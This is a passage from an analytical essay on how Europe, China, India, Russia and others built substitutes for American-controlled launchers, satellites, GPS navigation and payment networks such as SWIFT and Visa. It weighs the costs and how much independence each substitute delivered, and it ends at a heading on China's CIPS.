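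SpaceX filled the gap, launching four satellites in 2024 for Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. The European Commission had set aside about €180 million for the launches. ESA also moved an Earth observation satellite and an asteroid mission to Falcon 9. In June 2024, less than two weeks before Ariane 6's first flight, the European weather satellite agency Eumetsat gave up an Ariane 6 booking for Falcon 9. Eumetsat needed to protect an expensive satellite, and new rockets often fail. The first commercial Ariane 6 flew on 6 March 2025. *When Trump and Musk are mentioned in a celebration* (de Selding, 2025) reports that Philippe Baptiste, a French minister and former head of the country's space agency, immediately attacked Donald Trump and Musk at the celebration.

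No American had refused Europe anything, and SpaceX delivered the satellites safely. But Europe had paid for its own rockets for 50 years so that it could launch without the United States, and for about a year it could launch its large satellites only on American rockets, which undermined that purpose.

The episode also shows that a substitute needs constant new spending to keep up with the dominant supplier. *À quoi tient la pérennité du programme de fusées Ariane* (Villafranca Izquierdo, 2026) puts the development cost of Ariane 5 at about €7 billion and of Ariane 6 at about €4 billion. If Ariane 6 flies for 25 years, its development cost will average about €160 million a year before interest. In 2023 ESA's members also agreed to subsidise its operation by up to €340 million a year, about twice that amount. At nine launches a year, the full subsidy would come to about €38 million per launch.

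Even so, Ariane 6 is far behind Falcon 9, which flew 165 times in 2025 while Ariane 6 flew four times. Ariane 6's makers hope for nine or ten launches in 2027. The engineers of 1973 had also chosen proven technology over new ideas, which worked because the American government was busy with an expensive shuttle. When Europe made the same cautious choice in 2014, it ended up with a throwaway rocket just as an American company was making reuse routine. However well a buyer builds a substitute, how long it stays good enough depends on the supplier's progress.

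Villafranca Izquierdo argues that military interests help to explain why France keeps paying for Ariane. ArianeGroup also makes the M51 missile for French nuclear submarines, and work on the rocket keeps the same engineers and factories busy. France provided 55.6% of Ariane 6's development money and Germany 20.8%. Germany sees launchers more as an investment that should earn a return, and it is more willing to let companies compete. No public evidence shows that money for Ariane goes to the missile, but some governments suspect it does.

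### Satellites without American parts

European satellite makers found a cheaper way to escape an American rule in the 2000s. They took the American parts out.

The rule resulted from a dispute over China. American companies launched satellites on Chinese Long March rockets because the rockets were cheap. After two launches failed in the mid-1990s, the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes joined the investigations and allegedly helped China find the causes without the necessary licences. Congress feared that China would use the advice to improve its missiles. In 1998 it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export list back to the State Department's munitions list, where they had been until 1996. The change took effect in March 1999.

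Under the munitions rules, known as ITAR, a manufacturer needed State Department approval to export a satellite or its components and to share technical information with foreign customers. Licences took longer, and the rules also covered satellites built by others if they contained an American component. Since the rules barred munitions exports to China, one small American part was enough to keep a French satellite off a Chinese rocket. This was expensive because China's launch bids were as much as 40% below those of Western companies, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*.

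In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began selling satellites as "ITAR-free". The first was launched on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. Thales Alenia Space, which took over the business, then built one for the Indonesian operator Indosat to fly on a Long March rocket. Via Satellite's *ITAR: Balancing the Global Playing Field?* (2008) quotes a manager at Com Dev, a Canadian supplier of satellite equipment, saying the company had reduced its American purchases because the licensing delays were "unacceptable".

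American satellite makers said the rule was ruining them. Mowry (2000) reported in *A Strangled Industry* that American companies won 75% of orders for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999 but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000. A 2007 survey led by the US Air Force's research laboratory found that the American share of world satellite manufacturing had fallen from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. Companies told the laboratory that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. An article in The Space Review put the total loss since 1999 at between $2.5 billion and $6 billion, and noted that Alcatel's market share had doubled to more than 20% by 2004.

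Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that these figures overstate the rule's effect. The American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the rule was still in force. The satellite industry had also suffered in the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, when several American operators went bankrupt. The comparison with 1996–1998 is also unsound, because the statistics count satellites when they are launched, at least three years after they are ordered. Many of the satellites launched in that period, which was supposedly free of the munitions rules, had been ordered under them.

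Hoffner's last point does not apply to Mowry's figures, which count orders, but seven months is a short period in a business with so few contracts. The recovery is a stronger objection, because the American share could not have reached its highest level while the rule still applied if the rule had driven customers away for good. The rule probably reduced sales somewhat, mostly of satellites bound for China, and the companies that reported the losses in government surveys had good reason to report large ones.

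Thales Alenia Space had withdrawn its ITAR-free satellites by 2013. SpaceNews reported that the company's managers complained that the State Department was trying to bring every nut and bolt under the munitions rules. The State Department's investigators also found that the company's best-selling ITAR-free model, the Spacebus 4000, had never been free of American parts. Aeroflex, a supplier in New York, had sold components for it without export licences. A manufacturer can replace only the American parts it knows about, so its claim to independence depends on accurate records from every supplier.

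Washington relaxed the rule in any case. State and Defense Department officials concluded in 2011 that commercial communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security (Via Satellite, *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*, 2011). Congress passed the change, President Obama signed it in January 2013, and it took effect in November 2014. But Congress kept the ban on sending China satellites with any American component, however minor, so the main reason for building ITAR-free satellites remained. Hoffner suspects that the China ban made the reform possible by removing the main security objection. Most satellite operators outside China had kept buying American throughout.

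### Starlink and the war in Ukraine

Dependence on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, formed quickly. Its satellites orbit a few hundred kilometres up, so signal delays are short and users need only a small dish. Each satellite covers a small area, so the network uses thousands of them, which SpaceX launches on its own reusable rockets.

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled the modems of another American satellite network, Viasat's KA-SAT, which Ukraine's forces used. Two days later a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals, and Musk replied within hours that the service was on. By 2025 Ukraine had around 50,000 terminals. Soldiers used them to fly drones and direct artillery, and hospitals and power companies used them when other networks failed.

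The first fears of a cut-off came in October 2022, when CNN reported that SpaceX had told the Pentagon it could not keep paying for Ukraine's Starlink service, which it said would cost nearly $400 million over the next year. Musk dropped the request for Pentagon funding, and in 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for the service. Musk had also refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In 2025 Reuters reported that he had ordered coverage switched off in part of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

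The fears returned in February 2025, when Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine did not sign an agreement on its minerals. Musk denied the report. In early March the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for several days. Musk then wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, and said he would never do so. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that Poland was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable.

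No general cut-off followed, and Poland kept paying. The nearest alternative was OneWeb, a network of about 650 satellites that belongs to the French operator Eutelsat. Germany paid for OneWeb terminals in Ukraine, but in spring 2025 there were fewer than a thousand of them. OneWeb had also relied on SpaceX, buying Falcon 9 flights to finish its network after Russia stopped launching its satellites in 2022. In November 2025 Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, began a service that connects ordinary phones directly to Starlink satellites. Ukraine could not wait for a substitute while it was at war, and it came to rely on Starlink more in the year of its worst scare over losing access.

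### IRIS², the planned European constellation

The European Union's response is IRIS², a satellite network for governments, armed forces and emergency services that will also sell commercial capacity. The European Commission proposed it on 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so Ukraine's wartime experience cannot have prompted it, although the war made it easier to fund. At the time, the Commission hoped for first services in 2024 and a complete network by 2027. Ruitenberg (2024), in *Europe picks consortium for sovereign satellite constellation IRIS²*, describes it as an alternative to Starlink and to the constellation Amazon was building.

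On 16 December 2024 the Commission signed a 12-year contract for the IRIS² network with SpaceRISE, a consortium of the satellite operators Eutelsat, SES and Hispasat. The network would cost about €10.6 billion, including some €6.5 billion of public money, and reach full service around 2030. An agreement of 7 August 2026, made before any satellite had flown, raised the cost to €15.6 billion, as Tom's Hardware's *Europe expands its Starlink rival to 348 satellites* (2026) reports. It also added 66 satellites for defence and emergency use, bringing the network to 348, with 330 in low orbit and 18 higher up. The additions raise secure government capacity within the EU by 60%, according to ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* (2026). The other satellites will also have stronger security features, which helps to explain why the cost rose by 47% and the number of satellites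 by only 23%.

ESA now expects the first launches by 2029, with services starting gradually from then on. Eutelsat awarded contracts for all 330 low-orbit satellites in September 2026, giving €5.4 billion of the work to Aerospacelab and Thales Alenia Space and the rest to Airbus, according to Parsonson's *Aerospacelab, Thales Alenia Space Secure €5.4 Billion in IRIS2 Contracts* (2026). Eutelsat plans to invest €3.39 billion of its own by 2034. It expects more than €10 billion in revenue from the network by 2040, or about €1.1 billion a year starting in 2032, ten years after the Commission's proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Eutelsat Forecasts More Than €10 Billion in IRIS²-Linked Service Revenue* (2026).

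Some of the new money comes from individual countries that want their own capacity. Poland has committed €656 million and Hungary €500 million, and Spain has announced between €1.6 billion and €2 billion. In September 2025 Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, announced €35 billion of military space spending by 2030, with plans for a communications constellation for the armed forces. A German network would be useful if IRIS² were late again, but it would also take away one of IRIS²'s largest potential customers and compete with it for the same factories.

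IRIS² will not replace Starlink for most users. Starlink had about 7,000 satellites in early 2025, twenty times as many as IRIS² will have, and it sells to anyone. The secure service of IRIS² is for authorised government users in the EU, Norway and Iceland, which excludes Ukraine, the country that has had the most reason to fear a cut-off.

The consortium also has to buy launches, which ESA still listed as a future step in August 2026. Ariane 6 is the obvious choice, but many of its early flights are taken. Amazon, its largest commercial customer, has booked 18 launches for its own constellation. If Ariane 6 falls behind again, Europe will have to delay its alternative to Starlink or pay SpaceX, Starlink's owner, to launch it.

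## Satellite navigation: who built a rival to GPS and who did not

The European governments that paid for Ariane also depended on the Global Positioning System (GPS), which belongs to the US military. The military had spent more than $10 billion on it by 1999, according to Nextgov's *EU to launch homegrown satellite navigation system* (1999). Civilians have been able to use GPS for free since 1983, and by the mid-1990s pilots, ships' officers, surveyors and farmers relied on it.

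### How it works, and what Washington could do to it

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix a position if the receiver's own clock were perfect. Ordinary receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts the distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and needs a fourth satellite. It solves four equations of this form, one for each satellite i:

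√((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c × b = ρᵢ

Here x, y and z are the receiver's position, xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ are the position of satellite i, b is the receiver's clock error, c is the speed of light and ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i. A system that covers the world needs at least four satellites in view everywhere at all times, which requires about 24 in orbit.

GPS signals travel only one way, so the operator cannot see who is using the open signal, charge them or cut off individual users. But the US military could still degrade the signal for everyone or block it in a particular area.

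Until May 2000, the United States continuously added small errors to the open GPS signal, a practice called selective availability, which left civilian receivers wrong by up to about 100 metres. American forces and selected allies used a separate, restricted service with full accuracy (NDU Press, 2022). When President Bill Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000, he said in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) that the United States had shown it could deny GPS in a single region when its security was at risk. It would do this by jamming the open signal with a transmitter near the battlefield, while American forces used a military signal at other frequencies.

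Selective availability could not be limited to one region, as the US government's page *Selective Availability* stresses. This is relevant to two popular stories about why China and India built their own systems.

| Buyer | System | First operational satellite | Service declared | Position without GPS in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Galileo | 2011 | 2016 | Yes, worldwide |
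| China | BeiDou | 2000 | 2020 (worldwide) | Yes, worldwide |
| India | NavIC | 2013 | 2018 | No, too few working satellites |
| Japan | QZSS (Michibiki) | 2010 | 2018 | Not continuously |
| United Kingdom | Cancelled in 2020 | None | None | Only by using Galileo or another foreign system |

### Europe's case, and the American answer

In *Galileo* (1999), the European Commission argued that transport in Europe would soon depend for its safety on satellites that Europe did not control. It warned that a monopolist might one day start charging, and that Europe could not then build an alternative quickly. European companies would also be at a disadvantage in a market for navigation goods and services that the Commission thought might reach €40 billion a year worldwide by 2005.

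That forecast was generous. An American official put worldwide sales of GPS devices at a little over $9 billion in late 2003, according to Via Satellite's *GPS, Galileo Harmonization Talks Advance* (2003), though the Commission's figure also covered services. Hein, a German professor who worked on the programme for two decades, recalls in his memoir *Inside Galileo* that many of the official justifications were exaggerated. He thinks the only sound ones were breaking the GPS monopoly and securing Europe a place among the leading providers of high-technology infrastructure.

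The Commission had asked Washington in 1998 whether the two sides could build a joint system. The Americans ruled out any European share in owning or controlling the GPS satellites. But if Europe accepted GPS as the world standard, they would consider offering it a say in modernising the system, a promise of free access, notice before any withdrawal of the signal and an end to selective availability. The Commission turned this down because Europe would still have had no control over the satellites. Russia offered a full partnership based on its own system, GLONASS. The Commission welcomed the offer but did not want to rely on it.

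Fifteen months later the United States ended selective availability anyway. Clinton had committed in 1996 to doing so by 2006, so Galileo did not cause the decision, but it may have hastened it. In *Galileo and GPS*, a CSIS analysis, Lewis (2004) attributes the early date largely to a fear that degrading the signal was encouraging other countries to build their own systems. If he is right, the prospect of a rival led the United States to improve its terms before Europe had agreed to pay for one.

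It also made Galileo harder to justify, because it removed overnight the one complaint about GPS that ordinary users noticed, its poor accuracy. In November 2001 the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that Galileo would cost the public €2.5 billion. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany doubted that it was worth the money, according to European Sources Online's *Transport Council gives the go ahead to Galileo, March 2002* (2002), and in December ministers failed to agree on the funding. The US State Department wrote in *U.S. Global Positioning System And European Galileo System* (2002) that it saw "no compelling need" for Galileo.

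American opposition then became part of the argument for going ahead. On 1 December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers about Galileo's encrypted service for governments. Its signal would overlap with a planned American military signal, so the United States could not jam one without disrupting the other. He asked them to pass this on to their transport colleagues before they met, as AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) reported. The letter became public on 18 December. The same day, President Jacques Chirac of France warned that Europe risked becoming a "vassal" in space, according to Agence Europe (2001).

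The Commission answered with a note, published in full in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002). The note offered technical compromises on frequencies. It also complained that an American company was refusing to sell European manufacturers the encryption processors for military receivers, and would sell only complete receivers at 10 to 50 times the price. The end of selective availability had not settled this complaint.

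Transport ministers approved Galileo in March 2002. The Commission estimated the cost at €3.2 billion to €3.4 billion, and its consultants almost immediately raised the estimate to €3.6 billion, according to Via Satellite (2002).

Lewis calls the chance that the United States would have shut off GPS for Europe "nil", which is why many Americans thought Europe's stated motive was a pretext. He may be right about the probability. But when Clinton stopped degrading the civilian signal, he kept the power to resume and announced a second way to deny access. A better free signal did not give control to governments that wanted it. France in particular had wanted independence in space for thirty years, and the industrial reasons for Galileo did not depend on the accuracy of GPS.

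### A deal on signals and a bill for taxpayers

By 2003 American officials had accepted that they could not stop Galileo and were trying to make it compatible with GPS. Under an agreement signed on 26 June 2004, Europe moved its encrypted signal away from the frequencies of the new American military signal, as The Space Review describes. In return, the United States adopted the European design for the open civilian signal in future GPS satellites. In effect, the United States could still jam Galileo in a war zone without jamming its own military signal. Galileo therefore protects Europe if the United States degrades GPS or switches it off, but much less if the United States jams Galileo itself.

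Funding proved more difficult. Under the plan of November 2000, a private company was to pay two-thirds of the cost of putting the satellites into orbit, then run the system at a profit. GPS already gave anyone a good position for free, so the operator would have had to earn its income from the few customers who needed guarantees or extra precision. Talks with the bidders stalled in early 2007. In *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009), the European Court of Auditors judged the partnership unrealistic and badly prepared, and found that member states had held up decisions to protect their national industries. Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Lambastes Galileo Satellite Navigation Program* notes that the Commission never worked out what ordinary public purchasing would cost, even though its own consultants had advised it to consider that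 option.

In autumn 2007 the EU decided to pay the full cost of deploying Galileo. By then the estimate had risen from €2.1 billion to €3.4 billion. The public share therefore rose from €700 million to the full €3.4 billion, according to the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Select Committee on Transport First Report*.

In September 2007, the US government announced that it would buy the next generation of GPS satellites without selective availability, the feature that could degrade the civilian signal. This made a president's promise not to use the feature about as believable as such a promise can be, because the new satellites would not have it. European governments still took on the full cost of Galileo that autumn, which suggests that fear of a degraded signal was not their main motive. By then they had an industry waiting for contracts and nearly a decade of political commitment.

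Galileo began its first services in December 2016, eight years later than planned. French state auditors put its cost to 2020 at about $11 billion, or roughly €10 billion, ITS International reported. The 2000 plan put the cost at €3.3 billion, but that covered construction only. The Commission also expected running costs of €140 million to €205 million a year, so thirteen years of service from 2008 would have brought the planned total to between €5 billion and €6 billion. On that basis, Galileo cost a little under twice what its backers promised, without adjusting for inflation.

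Galileo has turned out well. It has more than 30 satellites in orbit, including spares, according to ESA's *Galileo Launch History* (2025). Its engineers had the advantage of designing for civilian users twenty years after GPS. The programme used SpaceX rockets in 2024 and returned to European ones with an Ariane 6 launch in December 2025. Twelve second-generation satellites are under construction. Hein recalls an American colleague thanking Europe for "the best investment in GPS", because GPS had improved so quickly once it had a competitor.

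### China: a missile story and an earlier start

China approved its first satellite navigation project, BeiDou, in 1994 and built the system in three stages. The first satellites, launched in 2000, covered China and its surroundings. There were too few for the usual method, so a user's device had to send a signal back through the satellites to a ground station, which calculated the position. That limited the number of users and revealed where they were. A second generation, which worked like GPS, served the Asia-Pacific region from the end of 2012, and the third gave worldwide service from July 2020. China had also signed a cooperation agreement with the EU in 2003 and contributed money to Galileo, but its involvement faded as BeiDou matured.

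A popular account traces China's satellite navigation programme to a humiliation in March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan to intimidate voters before the island's presidential election. According to the fullest version, in *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"* (Goward, 2023), the first of three missiles landed where it should have, but the army lost track of the other two because the United States had cut the GPS signal.

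There is little evidence that China lost the missiles because the United States interfered with GPS. Chan's report in the South China Morning Post, *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, attributes the claim to a retired Chinese military official speaking more than a decade later. Andrews, writing for a Chinese business school, calls the incident "alleged". Goward leads a group that campaigns for backups to GPS, so the story supports his cause. Selective availability could not have caused the loss, since it had no regional setting and an error of 100 metres does not make a missile disappear. The United States could in principle have jammed the signal locally, but the missiles may also simply have failed.

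Even if the story is true, the events of 1996 cannot have started a project that China approved in 1994. The EurAsian Times' *"Breathing Fire" After Yinhe Embarrassment* instead presents a 1993 incident as the catalyst, when the Chinese ship *Yinhe* supposedly lost its GPS signal on the way to Iran, though it dates the idea of a Chinese system to the 1980s. The retired official's version fits the later stages better, since he was talking about the second generation, which became the worldwide system. A military that believed it had lost missiles because the United States cut off GPS would have pushed hard to move beyond a crude regional service. As with enrichment and Ariane, the supplier's conduct probably helped to enlarge an existing plan, a sequence that recurs in China's chip programme.

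### India: a working system that lost its clocks

Indian accounts commonly say that the United States refused India GPS data for the battle area during the Kargil war of 1999, when Indian troops fought to recover mountain positions that Pakistani forces had seized in Kashmir. The United States could not have applied selective availability to Kashmir alone, and in 1999 every civilian user already had the degraded signal. Most likely, India asked for the precise military service and was refused, since the United States reserved it for its own forces and selected allies. If so, the refusal showed India only that it was not one of those allies, but that was still a good reason to want its own system.

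The Indian government approved its own satellite navigation system in 2006, seven years after the Kargil war. The system, now called NavIC, is regional and covers India and up to 1,500 kilometres around it. Seven satellites are enough because they can all stay over the same part of the world. The early budget was about 14 billion rupees (some $300 million), a small fraction of Galileo's. The first satellite flew in 2013 and the seventh in 2016. The open service was accurate to between 5 and 20 metres.

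Then the atomic clocks in India's first generation of satellites began to fail. India had imported the clocks, according to Deccan Herald, and five of the eight satellites that reached orbit between 2013 and 2018 eventually lost all of theirs. A satellite without a working clock can still fly but can't be used to find a position. India put its own clocks into the second generation. The first of those satellites has worked since 2023, but the next failed to reach its intended orbit in January 2025, which delayed the others.

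On 13 March 2026 the last working clock on the satellite IRNSS-1F stopped, three days after the end of its ten-year design life. That left India's NavIC system with three satellites that could help fix a position. In July the minister responsible for space, Jitendra Singh, told Parliament in a written reply that NavIC "cannot provide standalone positioning service", though it could still supply accurate time, Madhyamam reported. A replacement satellite was ready for launch, according to ThePrint.

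When NavIC dropped from four satellites to three, it could no longer provide positions on its own. The armed forces barely noticed, because nearly all modern military receivers use several systems, according to The Week (2026), and NavIC's three remaining signals can still improve a position provided by GPS or another constellation. India set out to build a substitute for foreign systems, but for now NavIC can only supplement them.

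### Those who stopped short

Japan set out to supplement GPS, which is the position India has ended up in. It had more at stake in GPS than any other country, with 44% of worldwide sales of GPS devices in 2003 against 30% for the United States, and its government had signed a joint statement with Washington recognising GPS as a global standard. But Japan's tall buildings and steep mountains block signals from satellites low in the sky. It therefore built QZSS, also called Michibiki, a few satellites that spend much of their time high over Japan and broadcast signals compatible with GPS. With corrections, the system can fix a position to within centimetres.

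Japan launched its first navigation satellite in 2010 and began regular service with four in 2018. The government has since decided to expand to seven, which would keep at least four in view over Japan at all times, enough to find a position if every foreign system failed, as TIMEWELL explains. A launch failure in December 2025 destroyed one of the seven. The satellite that reached orbit in August 2026 brought the number to six, and the long-term plan is for eleven, according to The Peninsula. Japan may thus gain an independent regional service by gradually adding useful satellites, without having quarrelled with its supplier.

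Britain did not build its own system. It had helped to pay for Galileo as a member of the EU, but lost its place in the secure work on the encrypted service when it left. In 2018 the government put £92 million into an 18-month study of a British system, estimated to cost £3 billion to £5 billion to build. It ended the programme on 30 September 2020. In its announcement, the government promised to look at other options and cited an estimate that losing satellite navigation would cost the economy £1 billion a day.

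The break-even rule suggests that a British system was not worth building. If it cost £5 billion, took ten years to build, lasted 15 years and cost £200 million a year to run, the yearly cost would be about £680 million at a discount rate of 3%. If a week without satellite navigation would cost £7 billion, building pays only if the chance of such a week is above roughly 10% a year and the British satellites would keep working when GPS, Galileo and the others all failed. Few events would disable every other system but not the British one. Jamming strong enough to block the others, for example, would probably block the British signal too. Britain can still use Galileo's open signal for free, and its forces still have the encrypted GPS service, so the extra protection would have been small.

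The UK government bought a stake in OneWeb in 2020. Officials told eoPortal that navigation was never the reason, though many people had assumed it was.

Most NATO forces also stayed with the American system. Many European governments had agreements that gave their forces access to military GPS, and Hein recalls that their defence ministries at first saw Galileo's encrypted service as a costly duplicate. Transport ministers and the Commission pushed for strategic independence, while the armed forces, which would have suffered most from a cut-off, were content with GPS. They trusted the United States with much more than navigation. Canada and Australia, which the EU once hoped to recruit as partners, also built no constellation.

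### Why nobody had to switch

Users could adopt Galileo without giving up GPS, because a single receiver can use several systems at once. The European Commission planned for this from the start. In 1999 it intended to use the same signal structure as GPS, and by 2007 it expected the shared open signal to lead to combined receivers (European Commission, 2007).

Combining GPS and Galileo in one receiver adds little technical difficulty. The two systems keep slightly different time, so the receiver has one more unknown to solve for and needs five satellites instead of four, but it has about twice as many to choose from. This helps in narrow streets, where buildings may block most of the sky and leave only three usable GPS signals. Because the satellites only broadcast, one person's use of Galileo does not improve it for anyone else, and a new system can be useful before it has many users.

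Because receivers could use Galileo alongside GPS, the EU could also guarantee demand for Galileo with almost no burden. It requires emergency-call devices in new car models, and smartphones sold since 2022, to be able to use Galileo. Manufacturers only had to choose a chip that received both systems, and drivers and phone users lost nothing.

ESA counts more than five billion Galileo users, but nearly all of them own devices that also use GPS. The figure reflects how widely manufacturers include the signal and is little guide to how many people would choose Galileo over GPS, a choice almost nobody faces. Galileo has taken almost no use away from GPS. But the United States has lost the ability to hurt other countries by degrading GPS, since a phone in Paris or Shanghai would keep working with the remaining systems. GPS likewise protects Galileo users. When Galileo broke down for about six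 days in July 2019, most of them noticed nothing because their devices fell back on GPS.

Nobody will pay for a basic service that three other operators give away, so the private partnership collapsed and taxpayers cover the whole cost. The EU spent €7 billion on satellite navigation between 2014 and 2020, according to the European Commission's *The EU budget enables an independent space and navigation policy for Europe*.

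### Jamming

Access to several constellations protects users against the failure of one system or a hostile decision by its owner, but it helps less against jamming, which has become the more common danger. Navigation signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, and the open signals of GPS and Galileo share a frequency band, so one transmitter can drown out both. Airlines flying near the Baltic have reported frequent interference in recent years, which European governments blame on Russia. A receiver that uses several bands is harder to jam, but a determined attacker can jam those too.

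Some new spending therefore goes to different kinds of signal. In November 2025 ESA's member states committed a record €22.1 billion over three years, €5 billion more than in 2022 (Bourigault, *Europe secures record space budget to boost independence*, AFP, 2025). ESA's plans for 2026 include the first test satellites of a navigation network in low orbit, which will try out new frequencies (Altagrove, 2026). Satellites in low orbit can deliver a much stronger signal than Galileo's, which orbit at about 23,000 kilometres, so a jammer needs more power to drown it out. British policy has moved in a similar direction since 2020. The UK government now stresses that critical industries poorly understand their reliance on satellite navigation, and it values the benefits of satellite navigation at £13.62 billion a year. For a country that already receives four constellations, a ground-based backup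 or a better clock may improve safety more than a fifth constellation would.

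## Payments and bank messaging: SWIFT, card networks and the dollar

Network effects are much stronger in payments than in satellite navigation, because a payment goes through only if both sides' banks belong to the same system, while a phone can use GPS and Galileo together whatever other people use. International payments have three layers: messages between banks, card purchases and transfers of dollars. The United States controls the card networks and dollar transfers directly, but influences the messages mostly by threatening sanctions, which forbid dealings with named people, companies or countries.

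### Messages, cards and dollars

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a cooperative near Brussels that banks founded in 1973 to replace telex. It links more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but does not move money. Belgian and EU law govern the cooperative, and Belgium's central bank leads its supervision.

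When a customer taps a card, the shop's bank sends an authorisation request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which passes it to the customer's bank and returns an approval within seconds. The banks settle the payment later. Visa and Mastercard are American companies, so they must stop serving a foreign bank when the US Treasury puts it under full sanctions.

Dollar clearing moves the money. Suppose a Turkish importer pays an Indian supplier in dollars. The importer's bank has a dollar account at one New York bank, and the supplier's bank has one at another. The Turkish bank tells the first New York bank, usually through SWIFT, to pay the second. The two New York banks then settle through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or through CHIPS, a private system that handles about $1.8 trillion a day. Although neither customer is American, the payment has passed through American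 jurisdiction. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients.

Secondary sanctions extend this power to dealings with no American link. The Treasury threatens to close a foreign bank's accounts in New York unless the bank drops a particular customer, even if that customer pays only in euros or yuan.

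The United States has also pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. In February 2012 a US Senate committee approved a bill that would have allowed sanctions against SWIFT unless it expelled them. The EU ordered the expulsion in March, and SWIFT complied. The banks returned in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. In November 2018, after President Trump left that agreement, SWIFT again suspended several Iranian banks. This time no European law required it, and EU governments opposed the American sanctions. SWIFT called the step "regrettable" but said it had acted to protect the stability of the financial system.

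Expulsion from SWIFT is less severe than losing access to dollars, because expelled banks can still send payment instructions by other means, though more slowly and with more errors. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks. Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, stayed connected until June, but the United States had already closed its dollar accounts. Gazprombank stayed connected longer because Europe paid for Russian gas through it.

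Governments and banks have built several substitutes for parts of this system.

| Substitute | What it replaces | Work began | First service | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir (Russia) | Visa and Mastercard | 2014 | 2015 | Works throughout Russia, in few places abroad |
| SPFS (Russia) | SWIFT messages | 2014 | 2017 | Used mostly inside Russia |
| CIPS (China) | Older routes for cross-border yuan | 2012 | 2015 | Growing, but much smaller than dollar clearing |
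| INSTEX (European states) | Bank transfers to and from Iran | 2018 | 2020 | Closed in 2023 |
| Wero (European banks) | Cards and PayPal | 2020 | 2024 | Between people and online, few shops |
| Digital euro (European Central Bank) | Cards | 2021 | 2029 at the earliest | Pilot due in 2027 |

### Russia prepares for a cut-off

On 21 March 2014, days after Russia annexed Crimea, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving cards from Bank Rossiya and a few other Russian banks with links to people under American sanctions. Some of the cards worked again within days. But the two companies handled most Russian card payments, including those made within Russia. That summer Western politicians also discussed expelling Russia from SWIFT.

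President Vladimir Putin signed a law creating a national card system in May 2014. In July, the central bank set up a company, NSPK, to run it, with capital of about 4 billion roubles, then a little over $100 million. Under the law, Visa and Mastercard had to either send their domestic Russian transactions through NSPK or lodge very large deposits with the central bank. Both had moved their domestic processing to NSPK by mid-2015. NSPK launched its own card, Mir, that December.

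Russians who already had a Visa card gained nothing by switching to Mir, so a 2017 law required banks to pay public employees, and later pensioners, through Mir cards. It also required all but small shops to accept them. By the end of 2021, about a third of Russian bank cards were Mir cards, and they accounted for roughly a quarter of card spending.

Visa and Mastercard left Russia on 10 March 2022. Their cards kept working in Russian shops and cash machines because NSPK had been processing those payments for nearly seven years, and banks let customers use them past their expiry dates. The rule on domestic processing therefore protected far more people than Mir did, since most Russians still paid with an American brand. It had also taken the government much less effort than persuading people to change cards.

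The same cards stopped working outside Russia. Russians abroad could not use them to pay hotels or withdraw money, and Russians at home could not use them to buy from foreign websites. Foreign visitors' Visa and Mastercard cards stopped working in Russian shops. Apple Pay and Google Pay also stopped supporting the Visa and Mastercard cards of Russian banks, and NSPK could not prevent this.

Mir's foreign partners included banks in Turkey, Vietnam, Armenia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. On 15 September 2022 the US Treasury warned foreign banks that new or wider agreements with NSPK could expose them to sanctions. Two large Turkish banks, İşbank and DenizBank, suspended Mir within days, and Turkey's three state banks followed. In February 2024 the United States sanctioned NSPK itself, and most banks in Armenia and the card system in Kyrgyzstan stopped taking Mir. These banks had working equipment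 and Russian tourists who wanted to use it, but they gave up the business because they needed their dollar accounts more.

Russia's messaging system, SPFS, followed the same pattern. The central bank began work on it in 2014, and the first company payment passed through it in December 2017. At first it was a poorer service than SWIFT, open only in working hours and limited to short messages. By 2021 it carried about a fifth of messages between banks inside Russia. In early 2024 it had about 550 members, about 160 of them foreign, compared with SWIFT's 11,000. The EU then barred EU banks operating outside Russia from connecting to SPFS. In November 2024 the US Treasury warned that any foreign bank that joined risked sanctions.

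### China's CIPS and the SWIFT messages inside it

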